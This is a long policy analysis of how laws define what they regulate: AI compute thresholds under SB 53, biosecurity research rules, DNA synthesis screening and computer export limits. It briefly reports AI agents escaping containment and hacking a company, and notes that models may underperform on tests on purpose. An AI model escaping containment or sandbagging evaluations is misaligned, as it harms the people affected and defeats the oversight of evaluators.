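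California was right to include the later stages of training. When the first compute thresholds appeared, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99 percent of training compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates of 10 to 20 percent for later training, and many observers expected that share to grow. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models followed the same pattern as OpenAI's o1 and o3, gaining ten points on Anthropic's capability index with almost no change in pretraining loss.

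Kaplan's figure matters for SB 53 only if it includes these stages too. It apparently does, according to a forum post that cites a clarification on Twitter (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). If so, most of the 2026 Claude models would be outside California's definition of a frontier model, but Anthropic hasn't said which models are the exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 and that Opus 5.5 probably did. This guess deserves some caution too, because he has considerably lowered his earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models.

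SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company. The law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a frontier model or has started to, so a single model above the threshold is enough, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. The models below the threshold are exempt only from the duties that SB 53 attaches to individual frontier models.

California's law wouldn't apply to a newcomer that never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, because it wouldn't count as a frontier developer, however high its revenue. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above that threshold. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating data, but a threshold for single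 training runs leaves out most of that compute.

### How fast the number goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the compute required falls tenfold in about 15 months (12 × log 10 / log 6), for example from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

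| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The 2023 executive order is now about three years old. If 10^26 had marked the point of danger then, and the sixfold annual rate had held since, the same danger would now begin at less than a two-hundredth of that compute. The sixfold rate may be an overestimate, since developers of newer models may train harder for the benchmarks used to estimate it. It is also an average across many skills and may not hold for a particular one, such as virology. Even at threefold a year, though, the threshold would be far too high by now.

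Whether the compute threshold should fall or rise depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If legislators want to cover every model that could help with a biological weapon, the threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient, but if they want to cover only the few most advanced models, it must rise as chips get cheaper and everyone trains bigger models. This explains how Epoch AI can suggest raising thresholds while Anthropic, according to 凤凰网, has been asking since June 2026 for a reduction to 10^25. Article 51(3) of the AI Act mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second a reason to raise it, so the Commission will have to decide which matters more.

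SB 53 asks the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models at the frontier. The legislature knew this would leave out some potentially dangerous models, since the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law. A drafter who wants to copy the 10^26 figure should state whether it is meant to track the frontier or to identify dangerous models. Otherwise nobody can judge later whether an update improved it.

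### Distillation and longer thinking

Distillation means training a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher), usually on answers the teacher has written. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the teacher takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the student takes 10^25, the student is well below California's threshold even if it is nearly as good at finding software flaws.

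SB 53 covers modifications to a "preceding foundation model", which probably includes pruning, where the developer shrinks an existing model by removing parts of it. The original's full training compute would then count toward the pruned copy. A distilled model, trained from scratch on another model's answers, is harder to call a modification because it contains none of that model's parameters. New York's original wording covered distilled models explicitly, which is probably the better rule for a law about dangerous abilities. That rule is harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to trace where the training data came from, and a company that had secretly copied a competitor's model would be unlikely to disclose it.

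Compute used when a model is running also weakens the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and generally does better with more time, but the extra time doesn't change its training compute. Two customers can therefore use the same model, with the same legal status, and get different levels of ability depending on what they pay for. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. They also ask whether a hundred small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

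A legislature could also count the compute used to run a model, but the developer can't know that figure in advance because it depends on customers, and nobody keeps a total for a downloaded model. Compute is useful as a threshold mainly because developers can work it out beforehand, and counting use would lose that advantage. It makes more sense to leave the threshold alone and require testers to run the model with as much compute as a determined attacker could afford.

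### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults and argue for a narrower use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a threshold should only identify models that might be risky. The developer would then notify the regulator, the model would be evaluated, and the results would help decide which safeguards it needs. Governor Newsom requested the expert report *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in the month he vetoed SB 1047. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that the law include a way to update the numbers, and to replace the measure if it stops working.

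This defense is convincing for false alarms. A weak model that crosses the threshold gets some quick automated tests and no further scrutiny. If those tests cleared nine in ten of the models that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10^25, officials would have roughly 10 to 30 left to examine with slower methods by the end of 2028, which seems manageable.

But nobody tests the models that a filter misses, so a first filter should sit well below the point where the danger starts. Kaplan's figures suggest that 10^26 is now too high. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help, but at the sixfold rate the gain would last only about 15 months. A second such cut, to 10^24, would leave the regulator dealing with far more companies, many of them small. The regulator also needs the power to call in a strong model that falls below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

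### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would then apply to the company's work as a whole, including models it keeps for its own use. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and say a legislature could use spending on compute instead, or accept either measure.

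They compare this with banking. American law regulates many financial firms according to characteristics such as size, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators approve medicines one by one because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. AI companies are more like banks in this respect, since they keep changing their models and the systems around them.

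Some risks also don't come from any single model, so a rule about individual models could miss them. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's AI. A developer might combine a very capable agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows a lot of it.

Kaplan's disclosure considerably strengthens the case for a rule based on a company's total spending. Such a rule still covers a company that can reach the frontier with runs below 10^26 operations, and legislators don't have to guess how many operations the next generation will need. Spending figures also change more slowly than models do, and generalist legislators can understand them. SB 53's revenue test is only a partial substitute. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion of investors' money and had no revenue yet would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test but wouldn't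 count as a large developer in California.

The main gap in a spending test is that it can miss small companies with dangerous models. At the sixfold rate, and with chip prices unchanged, a capability that costs $300 million in compute this year will cost $50 million next year and about $8 million the year after. The first company to reach it will probably be a big spender, but later ones may not be, and somebody who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards won't be. A spending test therefore works best for risks that first appear at the frontier. It does little about known dangers that become cheaper to create, a problem the California legislature left for a later law.

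The definition of covered spending also brings back some of the vagueness the test was supposed to avoid. The sample text counts work that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company near the limit could argue that some of its projects aim lower. Accountants would have to decide how to treat chips that serve both research and paying customers. These disputes are at least familiar, and easier for a court to settle than one about what an unreleased model can do.

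A law can cover the right company and still fall short if the duties it imposes are too narrow. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

California may come to rely less on thresholds. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, along with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The standards would cover the small developers that both compute and spending tests miss. But a standard that a two-person start-up can meet may require little of OpenAI, so California would probably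 still need a threshold for the heavier duties.

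## How biosecurity moved from lists of pathogens to tests of outcome and function

Officials who oversee research on dangerous pathogens have long used a pathogen's name as a proxy for its danger. A name is quick to check but only a rough guide, because a laboratory can make an unlisted virus more dangerous than a listed one. In July 2026 the US government stopped relying on names to decide which federally funded experiments need special oversight and began using a description of outcomes. Its rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have moved in the same direction, though less steadily.

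### The Select Agent list

The Select Agent Regulations control who in the United States may hold or transfer certain dangerous bacteria, viruses, fungi and toxins. According to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), laboratories must secure the material and keep an inventory, everyone with access must pass an FBI background check, and violations can bring up to ten years in prison. When registered laboratories send samples to one another, each sample carries its name and legal status, so investigators can trace where a stock has been.

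The list covers only what scientists already know. Officials may consider adding a new pathogen once scientists have named and studied it. The council called this "a reasonable model" because the regulations exist to keep known dangerous material away from people who want a weapon. Officials also consider matters outside biology, including public perception, economic impact and intelligence reports, so a scientist could not tell from an organism's biology alone whether it was on the list.

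It is easy to check whether a pathogen is on a list, as it should be when breaking the rule can send someone to prison. Lists work less well for overseeing experiments, because researchers often deliberately change an organism, and the changed version may be much more or less dangerous than its name suggests.

### Adding types of experiment

In 2012 and 2014 the government issued two policies, one for federal agencies and one for research institutions, that combined a list of biological agents with a list of experiment types. A project was reviewed only if it used a listed agent and involved a listed type of experiment, such as making a pathogen harder to treat. Requiring both kept routine work on listed pathogens out of review, but it also excluded every experiment on an unlisted pathogen, however worrying.

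A separate set of rules covered gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger abilities. In 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. A 2017 framework let funding resume if a panel in the health department reviewed the riskiest projects. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) says that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them unchanged. The panel never saw the coronavirus work in Wuhan that critics most wanted it to examine, because nobody referred that work to it.

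The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these policies and sorted research into two categories. Category 1 kept the double condition, requiring both a listed agent and one of nine experimental outcomes, but its list of agents was longer. It included the whole Select Agent list and pathogens that other official guidelines rate as high-risk. Category 2 had no fixed list of pathogens. It covered research that involved one of four outcomes or actions and used a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, or one that the researcher would modify into such a pathogen.

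Category 1 also included a fallback rule that drafters of AI policy could copy. If a biological agent that affects people had no assigned risk group, the policy used the containment level recommended in the standard laboratory manual. If the manual had no recommendation, as with a newly discovered virus, the institution had to assess the risk and choose a level itself. The policy could therefore cover a new pathogen without anyone amending the list.

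The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which led to the policy's replacement.

### The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on July 28, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

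- enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent
- disrupting useful immunity to it or weakening a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- altering which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating one that is eradicated or extinct

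"Biological agent" here means almost any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, so the name no longer matters.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents covered | named ones in Category 1, any with pandemic potential in Category 2 | any |
| Outcomes covered | nine in Category 1, four in Category 2 | seven |
| Further test | potential for serious misuse, or a significant threat | significant negative societal consequences |
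| Result | case-by-case review before funding | a funding ban, or review if the outcome is only a possibility |

The seven outcomes are also an enumerated list, but of effects instead of names, and each has a close counterpart in the 2024 policy. The drafters mostly removed the list of pathogens. That was probably the right list to remove, since new pathogens appear more often than new ways for a pathogen to be dangerous. But a list of effects can need revision too. Scientists have begun to worry about mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules. A footnote in the policy counts creating them as "enhancing the harmful consequences", presumably because a reader might otherwise argue that a new organism doesn't enhance anything.

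Some of the effects are also very broad. A scientist who adapts a human virus to a laboratory animal to test a drug has changed which hosts the virus can infect. Whether the policy covers that work depends entirely on the further test about societal consequences, so that test has to exclude a lot of harmless research.

It isn't precise enough to do that reliably. The policy defines "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with a "substantially negative outcome" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, which mostly restates the term. Its examples, which include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity, help a little, but it sets no numerical thresholds like SB 53's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

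The phrase "substantial risk" matters even more, because it separates banned research from research that the government may still fund. If a project "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, the policy calls it potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and a new review body must examine it before the government can fund it. For example, a laboratory might want to find out why a poultry vaccine is losing its effect, and its scientists might see a 5 percent chance that the work will produce a strain the vaccine can't stop. If 5 percent is a substantial risk and the strain could badly damage the poultry trade, the government can't fund the project. If 5 percent isn't a substantial risk, the project can go to review. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". It defines "has the potential" as a non-trivial likelihood in the eyes of relevant experts, but its definition of potential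 dangerous research uses "could potentially" instead.

### Who applies the definition

The scientist who leads a project must state in writing whether it meets either definition, and an official at the institution must certify that the application is truthful. If the research might be dangerous, the scientist and an institutional review committee weigh its risks and benefits and plan changes to prevent a banned outcome. A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides.

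The duty continues after a project is funded. If the project may have met the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop work at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Penalties include loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life sciences funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance is also "material" to federal payments, so a false statement could lead to a fraud case.

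Cautious universities will probably send too many projects for review, because a scientist who wrongly answers "no" may lose the university years of funding, while a wrong "yes" mostly leads to paperwork and a few months' delay. To catch less cautious universities, the review body may audit up to 25 percent of the "no" answers at random each year. At that maximum rate, someone who submitted four wrong "no" answers would have about a 68 percent chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75^4).

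The policy left some lists in place. The Select Agent Regulations and the export controls still apply, and officials must publish a new list of countries, institutions and people with whom federally funded scientists may not do life sciences research abroad. The government evidently still wanted lists to decide who may hold a pathogen or join a project.

The funding ban doesn't cover privately funded research. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a statute. Institutions that receive federal money must still report any privately funded projects that meet the definitions. The policy also doesn't cover purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so a scientist who uses an AI model to design a novel biological agent comes under the policy only when they propose to make it. A government group will monitor the overlap between AI and biology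 in the meantime.

### The 40 suspended projects

Officials began applying an outcome-based definition more than a year before the full policy came out. The May 2025 executive order broadly defined dangerous gain-of-function research. Two days later, according to Britschgi, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped considering new grants for research that met this definition. In June the agency announced it would suspend existing grants too, and in July it suspended funding for 40 projects.

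Hardly anyone liked the selection. Many of the projects involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and some arguably didn't meet the definition. Almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and avian flu viruses should have been included. He said the NIH staff who manage virology grants had "nullified" the order by not reporting the projects in their portfolios.

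That accusation comes from one side of a bitter argument, and honest disagreement could have produced the same pattern. Staff who fund virology may think such experiments are less dangerous than Ebright does, and the definition allowed that judgment. The same definition led one part of the agency to raise false alarms and, if Ebright is right, another to make serious omissions. A list of names would have made the omissions easier to prove, because anyone could have searched NIH's grants for the SARS virus if the order had named it.

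The order set a deadline of September 2, 2025, for the full policy, which arrived almost eleven months late. Even then, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged research on hold until the agency had its own guidance. The delay made the vague definition harder to work with, because for more than a year scientists had no review body to rule quickly on individual cases.

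### How scientists and universities received the 2026 policy

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy a "paradigm shift", but SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the wording would make the rules harder to understand. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, thought the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally.

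Lipsitch's complaint is more damaging because he wanted a policy of this kind. If a supporter who knows the field well can't tell whether the rule will be strict or lax, a university compliance office has little chance of working it out. In Diver's terms, the policy has very low transparency, and its congruence depends on later guidance.

Universities also have practical problems with the policy's text. CITI Program, which provides training for research institutions, points out that one part requires a review committee only where research might be dangerous, while another requires one at any institution with federal life sciences funding. The policy also gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 days in another. Counted from the policy's date of July 20, these periods end on November 17, 2026, and January 16, 2027. NIH uses the shorter period, and so does *New Government-wide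 Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), published by a federation of scientific societies. Careful editing would have prevented these mistakes, which are unrelated to the choice between listing pathogens by name and judging research by its outcomes.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A customer can order DNA from a company by sending it a sequence, the order of the chemical letters in the molecule. The Select Agent Regulations work best for physical stocks of an organism, but synthesis could let someone obtain a pathogen without such a stock. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote software to screen orders, and gene synthesis companies used it voluntarily.

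Federal policy has since changed its mind several times about what the software should look for.

| Year | Document | What suppliers should look for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | health department guidance | sequences unique to regulated biological agents | voluntary |
| 2023 | revised guidance | any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity | voluntary |
| 2024 | White House framework | matches to regulated biological agents, with a wider definition from October 2026 | condition of federal research funding |
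| 2026 | national policy | sequences identified by a federal list and algorithm | condition of federal research funding, with government checks |

The 2010 guidance relied on enumerated lists, namely the Select Agent list and the biological agents under export control. The 2023 version introduced a function-based criterion. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), "sequences of concern" now included any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated organism. But suppliers only had to adopt the wider definition "as soon as it is practical", a sensible concession because no official database of such sequences existed.

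The 2024 framework scheduled a move from a list of pathogens to a test of function. At first, its definition covered sequences whose best match was a regulated biological agent, unless an unregulated organism had the same sequence. According to guidance from Rutgers, the definition would expand on October 13, 2026 to include sequences from unregulated sources that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that suppliers could exempt sequences with no known risk. Phasing in a criterion gives companies time to build the tools they will need, but it also gives the next administration time to change the plan. The White House replaced the whole framework on November 5, 2026, about three weeks after the wider definition was due.

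### Why the National Academies preferred a better list

The case for screening by function goes back to 2006, when a federal advisory board asked experts to consider replacing the list of names with features predicted from DNA. The National Research Council answered in 2010 that scientists could classify a new sequence by comparing it with families of known ones, but that predicting what an organism would do from its sequence alone was a quite different task, which they couldn't yet do. The council thought that ability might be decades or "more than a century" away.

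A pathogen's danger is hard to predict because it depends partly on the people or animals it infects and on the environment, which affect, for example, how easily it spreads. The council ranked the prediction problems from easiest to hardest: what a single protein does, what a group of proteins does together, how a whole organism behaves in controlled conditions, and how an organism interacts with a host in nature. The properties that put a pathogen on the Select Agent list belong mostly to the last group. The council concluded that, for the foreseeable future, only actual experience with a biological agent would reliably show how hazardous it is.

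The report therefore recommended making the list clearer instead of replacing it. Officials would define how far a sequence could differ from a listed pathogen and still count as that pathogen, and how much of it had to be present, so that DNA companies could apply the list without guessing. The committee thought a classification system could do this but did not recommend one, because it hadn't studied the cost. It also described a "yellow flag" system, a shared database of worrying sequences that would prompt a closer look without making anything illegal. Sequences could be added or removed as evidence emerged, much faster than officials could amend the regulations.

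### The new case for screening by function

AI has weakened the assumption that a dangerous sequence will resemble a known one. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (2026), Able, Alexanian and colleagues argue that AI design tools can produce proteins that function like known ones but have different sequences, so comparison with a database may miss them. They want to supplement this comparison with models that predict hazardous function directly. Their plan starts with toxins, which they consider the most tractable, and moves to more complicated functions as the models improve.

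This contradicts the 2010 report less than it seems to. Able and colleagues begin with proteins, the easiest case in the council's ranking, and don't claim that anyone can already predict how a whole pathogen will behave. The council had also observed that someone who can't predict what a sequence will do can't design one that works. In 2010 that was reassuring, since designers had managed only a few modest successes with single proteins. Design tools are now much better, so by the same reasoning better detection should be possible too, at least for proteins.

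Detection also needs less certainty than the council wanted. The council was considering a law with prison sentences, which required more than a probable answer. A DNA company that gets a warning can call the customer, ask what the DNA is for, and refuse the order if the explanation makes no sense.

A model that recognizes hazardous proteins accurately could also help someone design them. The council was "deeply uncomfortable" with research whose only purpose was to predict the properties of listed pathogens. Able and colleagues propose that secure research institutions produce the training data and develop the models. This would reduce the risk, but the companies that screen orders would still need access to the finished tools.

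### Agreeing on what counts

A function-based criterion also needs agreement about the functions. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of a 2025 paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, reports an industry analysis of test sequences in which experts agreed on the risk of about 76 percent and actively disputed only 5 percent. The remaining 19 percent or so had been studied too little to classify confidently.

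Beal and Alexanian propose sorting sequences into three groups: ones to flag, ones to leave alone, and ones that are disputed or uncertain. Regulators could then enforce the rule on the first two groups without waiting for scientists to settle the third. Without the third group, a supplier that flags a doubtful order may lose the customer, and if it fills the order, the government may later decide that it broke the rule. This gives suppliers a reason to oppose strict enforcement altogether. Under the three-way system, they would know whether to flag about three quarters of the test sequences.

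The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already tests suppliers in roughly this way. Its monthly test, which began in August 2025, has 1,000 sequences. Suppliers should flag 200 and pass another 200. The other 600 are ungraded, so that NIST can learn how suppliers treat them. EBRC (2025), a research consortium in engineering biology, considered the test effective and wrote that industry generally supported its pass marks. It also wanted the definition of a sequence of concern to move beyond lists of organisms within 18 months, with federal funding for NIST to help.

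The breadth of the new definition is still disputed. Gene Godbold and colleagues argued in a 2025 article for limiting sequences of concern to those with demonstrated pathogenic function. A dangerous bacterium has many genes that it needs simply to stay alive, and its harmless relatives have similar ones. If "contributes to disease" includes all of those genes, suppliers will flag so many orders from ordinary laboratories that staff will soon stop taking the flags seriously. Requiring evidence that a sequence does harm leaves far fewer flags to check, and a supplier can explain each one to the customer.

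However, "demonstrated" means that someone has already done the experiment. A newly designed protein has no such record, so a rule limited to demonstrated function would miss the threat that most worries Able and colleagues. Godbold also co-wrote their paper, and the two positions can be compatible. A law could require suppliers to act on demonstrated functions and treat a model's prediction as a reason to ask questions. Researchers are trying to settle the question before Congress does, and Alexanian, Beal and others posted a preprint on a standard definition in March 2026.

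Leaving the definition to industry has its own dangers. Companies that sell DNA profit from a short list, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the body that regulates it, among the main challenges for screening policy. Beal and Alexanian defend industry's role, arguing that governments lack the expertise to judge individual sequences and that very strict national rules would drive customers to suppliers abroad. If companies do write the first version, somebody who does not profit from a short list should have the power to add to it.

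### The current screening policy and the bills in Congress

According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the November 2026 policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining "the list and algorithm" that determine which sequences are of concern. Suppliers get a list again after three years of official documents pointing toward an open criterion, but it now comes with an algorithm and an agency responsible for updating both.

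Anyone who spends federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the old system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements of compliance, whereas NIST will now verify their screening systems and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on funding.

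Privately funded buyers are outside the policy, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to cover every supplier. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would regulate synthesis more widely. The House bill was introduced on August 31 and then went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI hopes for a combined bill early in the next Congress, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year of enactment and tests that include AI-designed sequences.

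Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for it in June. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the signers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Major American synthesis companies also back legislation that covers the whole market, since it would bind competitors who now save money by not screening. Their support would presumably weaken if no one could specify which sequences to look for.

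### What an AI drafter can borrow

The definition in the research policy covers work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" an outcome, and an AI law could use the same wording. It would cover developers who aim for a dangerous capability, those whose models turn out to have it, and those who should have foreseen it. The duty to stop work and report within 24 hours would also suit AI, since capabilities can appear unexpectedly. But "substantial risk" would need a definition. "Seeks" would also be less useful than in biology, because a grant application describes an experiment's purpose, while a company training a general-purpose model usually wants it to improve at nearly everything.

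The three-way sorting of sequences should also work for AI test results. A regulator could publish examples of results that clearly meet a capability criterion, examples that clearly don't, and a middle group that leads only to further testing. Penalties would apply to the clear cases. If experts in AI security agreed on as large a share of test results as the biologists did of sequences, most developers would know whether their models met the criterion, and the regulator could use the disputed cases to decide what research to commission.

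The suspended projects suggest that a criterion should also be applied by a reviewer with no stake in the result. NIH asked the staff who managed the grants to identify the dangerous ones, and California asks AI companies to set their own capability thresholds. In both cases, the people who know the most also have the most to lose from applying the rule strictly. The 2026 research policy adds an outside review body and random audits, and an AI law could do the same.

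AI regulators have some advantages over their counterparts in biology. Thousands of federally funded scientists have to interpret the outcome test in the research policy, whereas at most a few dozen companies would have to interpret a rule for frontier models. Testing is also easier, because a developer can run a model on thousands of harmless stand-in tasks before releasing it, while researchers can't release a virus into a city to measure how fast it spreads. However, a model, unlike a virus, may perform below its ability in a test.

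Other differences make AI harder to regulate. The research policy relies mostly on conditions attached to federal grants, but frontier AI companies run on private money, so an AI law would need its own penalties. The Select Agent system depends on tracing physical samples between registered laboratories, but anyone can copy a downloadable model and pass it on without leaving a record.

DNA screening is a closer comparison for models that run on a company's own servers. The company sees each request, as a DNA supplier sees each order, and can refuse it or ask who the customer is. A downloaded model is more like a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the buyer's laboratory. The November policy requires such machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Developers can build refusals into a downloadable model too,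 but anyone who downloads it can remove them.

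## Setting technical thresholds in export control lists

Export control lists usually name a kind of product and set a technical threshold for it, whereas a list of dangerous pathogens only has to name them. This lets governments license sales of the fastest computers without licensing every laptop. Officials have been revising these thresholds for more than thirty years, so the history of export controls shows what happens to them as technology improves.

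### How a list entry works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Commerce Control List of dual-use items. Each entry has a classification number, as Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. A D in place of the A means software, and an E means technology, which in export law is the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that agree on common lists but make their own licensing decisions.

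Classifying a physical product can be quick. The exporter compares the product's data sheet with the parameters in the list entry, and if the product meets them, it needs a license for certain destinations. An unlisted product can also need a license because of its buyer or use. Entries for software and technology often have no measurable parameters of their own. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the lists generally cover software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item, and technology "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance.

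### Why these tests suit AI models badly

Both tests link the software or information to a particular product. They work well for a program that a company writes to run one listed machine tool. But if an engineer uses a chatbot to correct the code that guides a missile, the chatbot is unlikely to meet either test, because nobody designed it for missiles and the engineer could probably have found the error some other way. As a model gains capabilities, its link to any one listed item weakens, even though it becomes more useful for all of them.

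In its 2026 analysis, SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. The basic learning algorithm has so many applications that it would rarely count as "required", even if the finished model did. Training data is more revealing because people select and label it with a goal in mind. Many arms makers prepare or commission their own data, which makes the purpose easier to establish. SIPRI accepts that this approach doesn't settle the status of models and data sets that developers intend for many uses, although these can also end up in weapons. Controlling all of them would seriously disrupt ordinary trade.

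The lists also generally exempt software and information in the public domain, which would probably include many downloadable models. When a model needs a license, customs officers may have no physical shipment to inspect, so they may need digital forensics to prove that someone sent it abroad.

SIPRI wants governments to publish guidance on the two tests and to consider new entries, with parameters, for specific sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. That seems workable for narrow products, but someone would first have to find the right parameter for general-purpose models. Cremean found that US controls had so far focused on the hardware behind AI and included only a few, narrow software entries. Numerical thresholds have also been used longest for hardware.

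### Computer thresholds from 1992 to 2006

In 1992 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the later limits in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The figures below from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, where military buyers faced lower limits until 2000.

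| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about once a year on average. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit, so keeping that limit would have meant requiring export licenses for ordinary office computers.

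Congress worried that the limits were rising too easily. A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase by reporting on whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then checked the justifications.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole US system for controlling exports of high-performance computers ineffective. The system set a limit for single machines, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), but buyers could link many cheaper computers into a cluster. Engineers had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit was 28,000. MTOPS was also a poor measure of performance. It depended heavily on clock speed and ignored factors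 such as how fast the machine fetched data from memory, so the real performance of two computers with the same rating could differ by a factor of two.

GAO found that the president's August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. The administration had mostly considered the market, setting the limit slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS machines it expected to be widely available by early 2001. Officials justified such changes by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO pointed out in February 2000 that no law or regulation defined either term.

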